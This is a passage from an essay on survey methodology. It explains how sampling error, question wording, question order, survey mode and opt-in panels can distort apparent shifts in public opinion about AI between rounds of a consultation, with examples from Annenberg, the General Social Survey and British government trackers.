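| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

Only the two shifts on data centres exceed sampling error, and they come from the same question. Following the same people narrowed the interval for the shift in opposition from 9.7 to 7.1 points. Surveying different people each time would have required nearly twice as many respondents to get the same precision.

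These five rows cover three of the five repeated questions. The other two were about how much people had heard about AI and how often they had used it. In spring, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In summer, the figure was 59%, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). With the center's design effect of 1.67, a shift has to exceed 4.7 points to be significant, so this eight-point fall is also significant (p is about 0.001). The summer announcement does not mention it. The fall is odd because AI was spreading at the time, and a significance test cannot explain it. Perhaps people use AI less during the summer holidays.

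If we test one main answer from each of the five questions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01. The p-values for the change in opposition to data centres and the fall in use are well below that, while the other three are around 0.3. But the center also breaks the answers down by party, age and AI use. A reader could compare more than 350 pairs of percentages across the full sample and ten subgroups, counting every published answer and combined category but leaving out the circular breakdown of AI use by AI use. As many as 18 of these comparisons might pass the 5% threshold by chance.

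The subgroups are also small. With about 160 independents in each round, a shift among them has to exceed 14 points to be significant. In its first report on the spring round, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 72% of 115 independents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center later redefined the group to include people who did not state a party, and by that definition the figure was 61% in both spring and summer. Comparing the summer figure with the one in the first report would wrongly suggest an 11-point fall.

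### Showing that opinion has not changed

The summer announcement describes the share who think the government has done too little as "statistically unchanged", which means only that the test did not detect a change. Among the people who answered twice, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1, so the data are compatible with a substantial increase.

To claim stability, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change too small to matter. The researcher then tests two hypotheses, that opinion fell by at least this margin and that it rose by at least this margin. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that any change was smaller than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

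With a margin of five points, chosen here only for illustration, a researcher could call the expectation of a negative impact stable among people who answered the Annenberg survey twice, because the 90% interval for the change runs from −4.5 to 1.7. The same is true for "too much" regulation (−2.7 to 1.5). The researcher could not call the "too little" response stable, because its interval runs from 0.3 to 6.5 and so extends beyond the margin.

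Equivalence tests need large samples. To have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged opinion moved by less than five points, a developer needs about 1,700 people in each of two separate rounds, or 2,600 with a design effect of 1.5. With a margin of three points and no design effect, the developer needs about 4,800 people per round.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) had far fewer respondents, with 524 local officials in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and this rise remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The researchers found no significant change on specific AI policies or expected impacts and concluded that these views had generally "remained stable". But each official saw only five of the 15 policies, which left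 about 170 answers per policy in each round. Even before correction, a simple comparison of samples this small could reliably detect only changes of at least 15 points. The researchers used other answers to fill in the missing ones, which may have helped somewhat, and they acknowledge that the correction makes real changes easier to miss. Negative views also rose from 35% to 55% on a separate question about AI's effects up to 2100, which was part of an experiment, and this is another reason to doubt that views were generally stable.

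### Errors that the margin leaves out

Election results can be used to check how accurate polls are. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level races with the results. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins implied. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls. Part of the gap arose because some pollsters ignored their own weights when calculating the margin. Polls of the same race also tended to err in the same direction, by about two points on average, perhaps because they missed similar people or misjudged who would vote.

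Doubling every margin on this basis would be a mistake, because bias does not shrink as the sample grows, and so its size relative to the margin varies from survey to survey. Andrew Gelman, who worked on the study, agreed with this objection in a comment on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about the finding. Consultations on AI also do not have to predict turnout, but their estimates cannot be checked against an election result.

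Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a bias matters less for trends. If a survey overstates support by b1 points in the first round and b2 in the second, the observed shift is off by b2 − b1, which is zero when the bias stays the same. This is a good reason to compare rounds only within one series. Around the time of Annenberg's spring round, a Gallup survey reported in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed local data centres, against Annenberg's 49%. Annenberg offered a neutral option, which 30% chose, while almost everyone in Gallup's figures was either for or against. Comparing Gallup's spring figure with Annenberg's summer one would show a fall of about ten points, although opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's own series. Opposition also rose in a series by the company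 Heatmap, which asked registered voters an identical question four times. It grew from 42% in August 2025 to about 75% a year later, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

A bias that changes between rounds does not cancel out when they are compared. Supporters of a trailing candidate are less likely to answer polls, so bad news can make support appear to fall further than it has. People enthusiastic about AI might likewise ignore a survey invitation after a scandal. If the change in bias between rounds has a standard deviation of s, the total standard error is √(SE² + s²). If s is 2 points, with 1,000 people in each round and a design effect of 1.5, the significance threshold rises from 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the shift from 54% to 60% is no longer significant. Even with unlimited respondents, the minimum detectable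 change would be 5.6 points.

### Detectable changes and important ones

A survey's design determines the smallest change it can detect, but a detectable change may still be too small to justify revising a rule. How large the change must be depends on the harm that revising the rule or leaving it alone would do. In a second Public Record of the same size, a national shift of one percentage point would be statistically significant, but few developers would rewrite a rule over so small a change.

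A developer can set the smallest important change before the second round and then compare it with the whole confidence interval. If that threshold is five points, the rise in opposition to data centres meets it, since its interval for the same people starts at 9.0. In the invented example with a design effect of 1.5, the interval runs from 0.7 to 11.3 points. If sampling error is the only problem, some increase is likely, but it could be too small to matter. Another round would help to settle the question.

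Some developers may prefer to adopt a rule whenever support reaches a fixed level, such as 60%. A constant bias would then affect the decision, although it cancels out when support is compared between rounds. If true support stays at exactly 60%, sampling error will also put about half of all rounds below the cut-off, so the developer could repeatedly adopt and drop the same rule. The developer could avoid most of this switching by using two cut-offs, such as adopting a rule when support reaches 65% and dropping it only when support falls below 55%.

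## Changes in question wording, order and framing

Changes in question wording, answer options and question order contribute to M, the part of an observed shift due to measurement. To measure their effects, researchers give two versions of a question to random halves of a sample at the same time. The halves differ only by chance, so any gap between their answers beyond sampling error comes from the difference between versions.

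### Two classic experiments

In 1940 Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, and in one of their surveys 48% would not allow the speeches and 21% would forbid them. Opposition had fallen by 27 points on the "allow" wording and 33 on the "forbid" wording. Anyone who compared Rugg's "forbid" result with the later "not allow" result would have found a fall of only six points.

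"Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" may suggest approval, so people without strong views may hesitate to endorse either. The gap between the share who would not allow something and the share who would forbid it varies with the subject. In the 1989 General Social Survey, 32% would not allow marriages between black and white people and 19% would forbid them, but for a speech by an admitted communist the figures were 35% and 34%. A developer therefore cannot apply a standard correction when one word replaces the other.

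The same survey asks whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on various problems. Since 1984, it has asked a random half of respondents about "welfare" and the other half about "assistance to the poor". *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1988) reports that in 1985, 19.8% said the country spent too little on welfare, while 65.2% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith, 2006) puts the average gap at 43.7 points over 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents. This is the largest of the survey's 11 wording effects, which have a median of 4 points and include five below 1.5.

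The table sets some of these effects beside shifts between rounds of surveys on AI.

| Comparison | Kind of difference | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "Assistance to the poor" against "welfare" | Wording | 44 |
| "Solving the problems of the big cities" against "assistance to big cities" | Wording | 26 |
| "Not allow" against "forbid", 1940 | Wording | 21 |
| Local US officials who want government to regulate AI, 2022 to 2023 | Shift | 18 |
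| Opposition to new local data centres, spring to summer 2026 | Shift | 12 |
| Median of the 11 General Social Survey experiments | Wording | 4 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI, spring to summer 2026 | Shift | 3 |
| Support for legal rights for sentient AI, 2021 to 2023 | Shift | 1 |

An ordinary change of wording can alter results as much as many of the shifts organisers might want to interpret, and an unlucky one can alter them more than any of those shifts.

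### Why wording matters

Rasinski argues that wording changes which thoughts people bring to an issue. "Welfare" may remind them of waste and undeserving recipients, while "the poor" may remind them of people in need. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people hold conflicting considerations about an issue.

Education is clearly no reliable protection against wording effects, though the evidence is mixed on the older view that wording mostly sways people with little education or unstable opinions. In 1984, 51% of college-educated respondents said the country spent too little on "solving the problems of the big cities", while 18% said the same of "assistance to big cities", a gap of 33 points. Among people who had not finished high school, the gap was 19 points. The size of a wording effect can therefore depend on who answers, so a correction estimated on one sample may not suit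 another.

Someone can want the government to help poor people and still dislike the programmes they associate with "welfare", so their answers to the two questions can differ without either being a mistake. The artefact arises only when a researcher treats those answers as points on the same trend.

Answer options can matter as much as the question. In another experiment by Schuman and Presser, 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and 57% of a separate random group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. When a third group had to choose between the two statements, 46% blamed individuals. Some of the agreement with each statement evidently came from people's tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer read out.

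Surveys on AI use both one-sided and two-sided questions. For example, the questionnaire in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks how far people agree that "AI requires regulation", and also whether AI is "an opportunity or a risk". The invented statement that an AI assistant should refuse widely condemned requests is one-sided. If people were asked to choose between "refuse" and "help" instead, support for refusal might well be below 54%, even if nobody's values had changed.

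Organisers may also add arguments to a question to make it fairer. Kinder and Nelson (1990), in *Empirical Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses*, compared questions that mentioned the rival arguments in a public debate with questions that left them out. The arguments made it easier for people to express an opinion, but the opinions were generally no more stable. Adding arguments in a second round could therefore reduce "don't know" answers and raise the percentages on both sides.

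Earlier questions also affect answers. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from communist countries. About 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because it seemed fair to apply the same rule to both sides. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% and 75%. Support rose by 18 points when the question about communist reporters came first, but by only 2 when it came second. Using the same order in both years removes the artefact caused by changing it, but the measured trend still depends on which order the researcher chose.

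### Experiments with questions about AI

Randomised tests of wording are rarer for questions about how AI should behave. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked Americans about ways to resolve moral disagreements, such as democracy and debate. They randomly varied the answer options, for example by reversing the order of "agree" and "disagree" or by asking how good the result would be. These changes made little difference. But agreement fell when they told people the procedure would reach a conclusion opposed to their own view on abortion.

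The researchers also described a future society in which wise and well-meaning people made the decisions, and then one in which AI systems with the same qualities did. Agreement was much lower for the AI systems. However, the human version appeared in an earlier survey and the AI version only in the second, so the gap could partly reflect different respondents. This is less likely because a basic question repeated in both surveys drew similar answers. Randomly assigning respondents to the human or AI version within one survey would have been a better design.

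Consultations often brief participants first, and changing the briefing can have the same effect as changing the question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that organisers could copy. Participants answer questions on topics such as loss of human control and AI's effect on society, read a briefing packet, and then answer again. The researchers vary how much the packets describe AI in human-like terms.

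### How consultations lose comparability

A change of format can make answers to an entire set of questions incomparable. In the Public Record, people chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, but could select any number of 20 possible harms that worried them. The average share choosing each hope therefore could not exceed 3/17, or 18%, while every harm worried at least a quarter of respondents. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the two sets of figures. If the next round asked for only the three most worrying harms, the average share choosing each harm could not exceed 15%, and readers might mistake the drop for a real decline in Americans' worry.

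Statements written by participants are even harder to compare, because a new group writes new ones. Collective Constitutional AI averaged about 140 votes on each of the 275 statements that remained. Even if the organisers put the same statements to a second group of the same size, the minimum detectable change for each would be about 17 percentage points. They could detect smaller changes by choosing a few statements from the first round and showing them to every participant in the second before anyone writes new ones.

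### The British survey of 2022 and 2024

A survey by two British research institutes shows how difficult it is to keep questions constant while AI changes. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports answers from 4,010 people in November and December 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the second wave, which has the same title, covers 3,513 people in October and November 2024.

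| Feature | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Tasks that people commonly think require "intelligence" | Tasks that people commonly think require "human reasoning and logic", plus a new sentence about generating text, images, music or videos |
| Uses of AI that each person considered | 9 out of 17 | All 8, of which 6 came from the first wave |
| Who should be most responsible for safe use | Up to two answers | No limit mentioned |
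| Sample | Great Britain, one company's panel | United Kingdom, another organisation's panel |

The six repeated uses are facial recognition in policing, welfare eligibility, cancer risk, loan repayment, driverless cars and robotic care assistants. In both waves, people rated the benefit of each use and their concern about it separately. The researchers also repeated questions about what would make people more comfortable with AI and whether accuracy mattered more than an explanation. Even the repeated questions may have changed slightly. The first report gives the share who found a use "somewhat or very concerning", and the second gives the share who found it "very or fairly concerning", though the difference may only be a looser description of the same options.

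Concern about the use of AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59%, and the share who said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable rose from 62% to 72%. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls such comparisons indicative, not conclusive, because the samples differ. The new definition and the different set of uses are further reasons for caution, but they probably do not explain all of the rise in concern about welfare decisions. Everyone heard the new definition, yet concern about driverless cars rose only from 72% to 75%. To explain the whole rise, the definition would have had to affect concern about welfare decisions far more than concern about driverless cars.

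The answers about responsibility look much less comparable. In 2022, 41% chose an independent regulator and no other answer exceeded 26%. In 2024, a regulator and the companies developing AI were each chosen by 58%. The percentages for all seven named bodies added up to about 171% in 2022, while those for just four of them added up to about 180% in 2024. People must have picked more answers on average in 2024, perhaps because they were no longer limited to two. The apparent 17-point rise in support for a regulator therefore cannot be taken as a change of opinion.

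### The bridge

A developer who wants to improve a question can do so without losing the trend by running a bridge. In the second round, a random half of the respondents gets the old wording and the other half gets the new one. Let a1 be the share who agree with the old wording in the first round, a2 the share who agree with it in the second, and b2 the share who agree with the new wording in the second. Then

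trend = a2 − a1

wording effect = b2 − a2

The two add up to b2 − a1, the shift the developer would have reported without a bridge. People must be assigned to the halves at random, and each person should answer only one version, since answering one could influence the answer to the other.

Suppose 54% of respondents agreed with a statement in the first round of a consultation, and in the second round 55% agreed with the old wording and 60% with the new. The best estimate is that agreement rose by one percentage point between rounds and that the new wording added another five.

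The cost is precision. Without a bridge, the standard error of the trend is 2.24 points with 1,000 people in each round and support near 50%. With a bridge, only 500 people in the second round answer the old wording, so it becomes

√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/500) = 2.74 points

Splitting the second-round sample equally between the old and new wording raises the minimum detectable change in the trend from 6.3 to 7.7 points, the same loss of precision as from a design effect of 1.5. The developer would need 2,000 people in the second round to avoid this loss. Giving more people the old wording makes the trend estimate more precise but the estimate of the wording effect less precise.

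| Old and new wording in round two | Standard error of the trend | Standard error of the wording effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 2.24 | Unknown effect |
| 700 and 300 | 2.46 | 3.45 |
| 500 and 500 | 2.74 | 3.16 |

In the example with 55% and 60%, the 95% interval for the trend runs from −4.3 to 6.3 points and the interval for the wording effect from −1.1 to 11.1. Neither is statistically significant, although the six-point shift would have been without the bridge. The developer should not treat the wordings as interchangeable and merge the two halves on this basis, because a bridge of this size would usually miss a wording effect of five points.

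From the third round on, everyone can get the new wording. To estimate the change from round one to round three, the developer adds the change measured with the old wording between rounds one and two to the change measured with the new wording between rounds two and three. The standard error of this sum is 3.9 points, because each change has its own sampling error. The sum also assumes that both wordings would have shown the same trend, and the experiment with the communist reporters suggests they may not.

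A developer who has already changed the wording can still test both versions side by side and subtract the difference. This works if the wording effect has stayed the same since the change. Smith found no significant change over time in 8 of the 11 effects in the General Social Survey, but effects can fade. Frankovic describes questions about whether the Iraq war had been worth its costs. At first, more Americans said yes when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it mentioned "the result of the war", but the gap later shrank or disappeared.

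Organisers can also run both wordings in every round, as the General Social Survey does. With 500 people per version, each trend has a standard error of 3.16 points, but the average of the two has a standard error of 2.24, the same as if all 1,000 people had been asked one version. Splitting the sample therefore loses no precision when the two trends agree. If they differ, the developer learns that the trend depends on the wording.

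### When old wording becomes obsolete

Fixed wording may become obsolete, especially in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A consultation that keeps using questions about the chatbots of 2023 could produce a reliable trend on a topic that no longer matters. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a presentation on the two British waves, Modhvadia lists the difficulty of tracking attitudes while remaining "responsive and timely" among the project's lessons.

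An outdated question can create a false trend. The General Social Survey kept a question about spending on "halting the rising crime rate" while crime was falling in the 1990s. In 1984 this wording drew 12.8 points more support for extra spending than "law enforcement" did, but by 2004 the gap was only 4.6 points. The change in support was therefore about eight points more negative with the old wording, a discrepancy that was visible only because the survey used both. Smith suggests that people may have noticed that crime was no longer rising, though "law enforcement" may also have become more appealing.

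Organisers can meet most of this objection by keeping a small core of questions fixed and letting the rest change. The General Social Survey has asked the same spending questions since 1973 (Smith and Son, 2019). When it added new spending items, it put them after the original 11, where they could not influence the answers to them. An AI consultation should likewise put its core questions first and keep the introduction, definition of AI, answer options and limit on answers the same in every round.

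The core should also avoid product names and claims about current events, which date quickly. A statement such as "An AI assistant should refuse a legal request that most people find morally wrong" could last for years, although its meaning may shift as assistants gain new abilities. If the developer commits in advance to testing only ten core questions for change, the minimum detectable change with a Bonferroni correction is 8.2 points, compared with 9.1 for 40 questions. If a core question becomes misleading, the developer can replace it through a bridge, preferably without replacing the others in the same round.

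## Changes of survey mode and platform

An identically worded question can get different answers when a survey moves from face-to-face interviews to a website. A survey's mode is the channel through which people answer. Many long-running surveys changed mode during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their experience is the best guide to what may happen when an AI consultation changes platform.

### Who answers and how they answer

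A new mode changes who takes part (a selection effect) and how the same person answers (a measurement effect). Selection effects arise because some people ignore a letter with a web address but would talk to an interviewer, and others do the reverse. *Effects of Mode and Transitioning to a Mixed-Mode (Web/Phone) Design* (Hu, Freedman and Kamens, 2025) reviews several reasons for measurement effects. People tend to give more positive answers to an interviewer, who may also put them under time pressure. Respondents are also more likely to choose the last option when they hear a list and the first when they read one.

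Suppose that 54% agree with a statement face to face in one round, and 60% agree on the web in the next. The shift is a sum of three parts:

shift = change in opinion + selection effect + measurement effect

The change in opinion is the shift an unchanged face-to-face survey would have found. If that shift is zero, and 57% of the web respondents would have agreed had an interviewer asked them, the selection effect is three points (57 − 54) and the measurement effect is another three (60 − 57). But the researcher never observes the 57%, so the six-point difference between the two rounds looks like a change in opinion.

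A researcher can estimate the combined effect of selection and measurement with a bridge, which means randomly inviting people in the same round to one mode or the other. This is enough to correct a trend, but it does not separate the two effects, because different people respond to each invitation. To isolate the measurement effect, the researcher can recruit people first and then randomly assign a mode to those who agree to take part. Weighting can reduce selection effects, but DESNZ, the British energy department, warns in a technical report on its own survey that weighting cannot remove measurement effects.

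Hu and colleagues studied a 2021 survey of Americans who care for older people. The survey randomly assigned half of the carers to a telephone interview and offered the other half a choice of telephone or web. In the second half, 56% of respondents chose the web. Only 3% of 223 questions got significantly different answers in the two halves. To isolate the effect of survey mode on answers, the researchers matched 528 web respondents with telephone respondents of similar age, education and other characteristics. After matching, 10% of the questions differed, though the differences were small. Since about 5% would differ by chance, this survey could probably have added a web option with little harm to its trends. However, many of its questions concern carers' own experiences, and matching cannot remove differences that the researchers did not measure.

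### The General Social Survey after 2018

The General Social Survey had a much rougher transition. NORC, the research organisation that runs it, interviewed Americans mainly face to face from 1972 to 2018. In 2021 it instead sent invitations by post to an online questionnaire, and 88% of the 4,032 respondents answered on the web. In 2022 it mixed the two modes, with 46% of respondents answering on the web and 44% face to face, and it mixed modes again in 2024.

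Religious belief and affiliation in the United States appeared to fall sharply in 2021. The share of Americans with no religious affiliation rose from 23% in 2018 to 29%, according to AEI's *Faith After the Pandemic* (2023). Strong affiliation and the belief that the Bible is literally true, which had held steady for years, fell as well. Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024), in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*, attribute the apparent decline to the survey's switch to the web. The response rate had dropped to 17%, and they argue that the most religious people were especially likely to be missing. They support this with data from people the survey had interviewed before, because researchers already knew how religious the nonrespondents in that group had been.

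There are other explanations for the decline. Pew Research Center (2021) found that its online panel looked less religious than its telephone surveys even when the questions were identical. Selection could explain this too, but people may also exaggerate their churchgoing to an interviewer. NORC also changed its questions about religious affiliation in 2021. Some of the decline may have been real. AEI re-interviewed the same people to avoid the problem of changing samples, and reports that twice as many adults attended services less often than before as attended more often. But people can stop going to church during a pandemic without losing their faith.

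The 2022 round helps to choose between these explanations because it used both modes. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of respondents who described the Bible as the word of God. It was 29.2% in 2018 and 29.9% among people who answered face to face or by phone in 2022, but only 20 to 22% among web respondents in 2021 and 2022. The share was lower only among web respondents, which is strong evidence against a sudden collapse of faith.

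Belief may still have changed. About 39% of the face-to-face interviews in 2022 were with people NORC had first invited to answer on the web. If people who don't respond to a web invitation are more religious than average, the 29.9% figure is too high and could hide a modest real decline.

NORC's *What's New in 2022* recommends that anyone reporting results from 2021 or 2022 warn readers that differences from earlier years may reflect real change, the new methods or both. NORC does not claim that face-to-face answers are closer to the truth. Interviewers' presence probably affected the answers in every face-to-face round, so it had little effect on the trend. The new mode has its own distortions, such as people skipping questions or giving up partway through, and their size and direction vary from question to question.

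### Experiments on the new design

NORC also used the 2022 round for an experiment. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs in the General Social Survey* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. NORC randomly assigned households to receive either a web invitation or a visit from an interviewer first, then offered the other mode to people who had not responded. To save money, it followed up in person with only about a fifth of the non-respondents in the web-first group.

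Among people who answered in the first mode, 30% of the 614 response percentages differed significantly between the groups. Once people who answered the follow-up were included, fewer than 4% did, no more than expected by chance. The web-first sequence was also considerably cheaper per interview. A developer could conclude that the order of modes matters little as long as people who ignore the first invitation get a second one in another mode.

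The result is less informative about measurement effects. Each in-person follow-up in the web-first group represents about five households, so after weighting, web answers probably make up around a quarter of both groups. Any measurement effect would therefore shift the results of both by about the same amount. The experiment also compares two new designs, so it cannot establish that either is comparable with the 2018 survey.

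Sparkman and colleagues report two further experiments, both on how the web questionnaire displays questions. Arranging several questions about abortion or suicide in a grid made little difference, but displaying an extra answer option made a large difference. Interviewers had always accepted answers such as "no opinion" or "it depends" when people volunteered them, but did not read them out. A web questionnaire must either show or omit such an option, so NORC showed it to a random part of the web respondents. The percentages below for people who chose one of the two main answers are calculated from the published figures.

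| Round and mode | Marijuana should be legal | Same, without "no opinion" | Most people can be trusted | Same, without "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, face to face or phone | 59.0% | 63% | 33.9% | 36% |
| 2022, face to face or phone | 67.8% | 72% | 26.2% | 29% |
| 2021–22, web, option hidden | 74.6% | 75% | 34.5% | 35% |
| 2021–22, web, option shown | 61.7% | 75% | 17.6% | 28% |

An analyst comparing the web answers with those of 2018 would find that support for legal marijuana had risen by 16 points or by 3, depending on which of the two web versions they used. Leaving out people with no opinion makes the two versions agree. This doesn't work for the question about trust, where a gap of six points remains after the analyst leaves out "it depends". That option attracted about half of the people who would otherwise have said that most people can be trusted, but less than a third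 of those who would have said "you can't be too careful". Dropping the undecided is therefore safe only if they would have divided the same way as everyone else.

Researchers have also tried to recover the trend by weighting. The preprint *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* (2026) provides separate weights for the 2022 and 2024 rounds, so that web respondents and people who spoke to an interviewer each match the same demographic totals. Of 143 attitude questions, the interviewer-led answers were closer to the 2016–2018 results on 70% and the web answers on 30%. If mode made no difference, the split should be roughly even. Since the pattern persists after demographic adjustment, it must come from measurement effects or from traits that the weights do not cover, such as religiosity. Closeness to the old results does not make an answer more accurate, however,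 because an accurate survey should differ from them where opinion has changed.

### How British surveys handle a break

The British government has tended to declare a break and start a new series when it changes a survey's mode. BEIS, then the department for business and energy, ran a Public Attitudes Tracker that covered artificial intelligence among other topics. It interviewed people face to face until March 2020, when it also ran a parallel version on an online panel. It used the panel for the next four waves and then, from autumn 2021, posted invitations to randomly selected addresses. BEIS tells readers not to compare the newest series with either earlier one, "due to selection and measurement effects".

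The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presents no trends from its new Public Engagement Survey, and will do so only when it has further rounds of the survey. DSIT (2026) collected 30,698 usable responses, online or on paper, between November 2025 and March 2026. Questions on digital skills and internet use were previously part of another department's Participation Survey, but DSIT says the two sets of figures are not directly comparable because both the methods and the questions differ.

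DSIT's separate tracker on data and AI uses two modes in every round. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) describes the fourth wave, in which the research company Savanta surveyed 4,947 adults online and telephoned 200 people who make little use of digital technology, whom an online survey would miss. In the online sample, 76% trusted academic researchers and 33% trusted social media companies. In the telephone sample, the figures were 42% and 6%. The gaps could come from making little use of digital technology or from talking to an interviewer, and the data don't show which, because nobody in the online group answered by telephone. For this reason, DSIT advises caution in comparing the samples. Interviewing some regular internet users by telephone as well would isolate the effect of the mode.

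The tracker can still follow each group over time, because each group's survey mode stays the same. But with 200 telephone respondents per wave, a share near 50% has to move by more than about ten points for the change to be statistically significant.

Other British surveys continue their trends across a change of mode. The Public Attitudes to Science survey moved from face-to-face interviews in 2019 to a mainly online questionnaire in 2025. Ipsos' *Scope and Approach* cautions against relying on sudden, unexplained changes between those years and tries to judge each against the longer trend. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports that the share who think scientists want to make life better for the average person fell from 82% to 70%. People tend to answer more positively to an interviewer, so some fall would be likely even if trust had not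 changed. Without a parallel run, nobody can say how much of the 12-point fall the change of mode explains.

### Moving an AI consultation to another platform

AI consultations differ in more than the channel. Some platforms show participants what other people think before they answer.

| Platform | What participants see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion panel | A fixed question with fixed answer options | Choose an answer alone |
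| Polis | Statements by other participants and, if the organisers wish, a map of opinion groups | Agree, disagree or pass, and add statements |
| Remesh | A moderator's question, then other participants' replies | Write a reply and rate other people's replies |
| AI interviewer | Follow-up questions that depend on their earlier answers | Explain their views in their own words |

A Polis vote is not equivalent to a panel answer, even if the statement is the same. Polis adds a "pass" button, and the General Social Survey experiments suggest that many people will choose such an option when they see it. Participants also see only some of the statements, and in Collective Constitutional AI they voted on about one in seven. The statements they have just read can bring to mind considerations that a panel question would not.

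Seeing other people's opinions can influence answers. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a social news website a single positive vote as soon as they appeared. On average, these comments' final scores were about 25% higher than those of comments that did not receive the added vote. A consultation that displays popular replies while people are still voting could likewise turn a small early lead into apparent consensus. If organisers stopped displaying those replies in the next round, support might fall even if nobody's values had changed.

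This influence also makes the results less precise, because people in one session read the same replies and their answers become more alike. With m people per session and a correlation of ρ between the answers of people in the same session, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For sessions of 100 people and a correlation of only 0.02 between answers within a session, the design effect is about 3. A thousand participants then give as much information as 336 people answering alone, and the minimum detectable change between two such rounds rises from 6.3 to 10.8 percentage points. If all 1,000 take part in a single session, the organisers cannot estimate the design effect, so several smaller sessions are better for measuring change.

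AI interviewers raise another problem, because each person gets partly different questions. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), Soubhik Barari and colleagues tested chatbots that asked for more detail in a web survey of 1,800 people. The replies became more detailed and informative, though respondents enjoyed the survey slightly less. The extra detail is useful within a round, but it can make comparisons between rounds misleading. If 20% of people mention privacy in a comment box in one round and 35% mention it in the next to a chatbot that keeps asking for further concerns, people may care no more about privacy than before. The chatbots also sorted replies into categories and asked people to confirm the result, and some people tended to accept categories that did not fit.

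Replacing the model behind an AI interviewer amounts to replacing every interviewer at once. Organisers should therefore record the model and its instructions, and test a new model alongside the old one while both are available.

Comparing different exercises is even riskier. A difference in results between Anthropic's Public Record and its AI-led interviews with Claude users could come from who took part or from the method, as with DSIT's online and telephone samples.

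A developer who wants to move from a panel to Remesh can recruit everyone from the same source, ask a few core questions privately, and then randomly assign people to a questionnaire or a dialogue. The private answers continue the old series, provided the recruitment and the questionnaire have not changed. They also show whether people with particular views drop out of the dialogue. Repeating the core questions at the end of both versions measures how much more the dialogue changes people's answers than the questionnaire does. A developer who cannot afford this can avoid a misleading comparison by starting a new series, as DSIT did.

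## Opt-in samples, professional respondents and AI-generated answers

Most AI consultations survey people who volunteered for an online panel. Such an opt-in sample can match the public in age and education but still differ in its views. Some answers may also come from people who only want the payment, or from software.

### How panels find people

Companies recruit opt-in respondents through advertisements on social media and search engines, websites that offer rewards, and self-enrolment, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Some buy respondents from an aggregator, a marketplace that pools them from many sources. The organiser usually sets quotas for how many people of each age, sex or education level the survey needs, then weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. A probability panel instead invites people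 chosen at random. Pew mails its invitations to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90 to 98% of Americans. People can still decline, so a probability panel also contains some self-selection.

Quotas and weights remove bias only if the people who take part hold the same views as the rest of their demographic group. Suppose that 10% of men over 65 without a degree use AI, and that 60% of the users but only 30% of the non-users would let an AI assistant spend money without asking first. Support in this group is then 33%. If 40% of the panel members in this group use AI, the survey will show 42% support. Weighting by age, sex and education cannot correct this, because it adjusts the size of the group but not the share of AI users within it.

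Weighting by AI use would solve the problem in this example only if the organiser had a reliable figure for how many people use AI. Other differences have no census figure. In the Public Record, Anthropic found that nearly two-thirds of people who use AI every day both at work and at home describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. These daily users were also less worried about every harm on the list. If a panel attracts people who like new technology, demographic weights will not reveal it. The Public Record sampled only people who are online but weighted them to match all US residents aged 16 and over, so internet users stand in for people without internet access.

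### The Global Dialogues and OpenAI's survey

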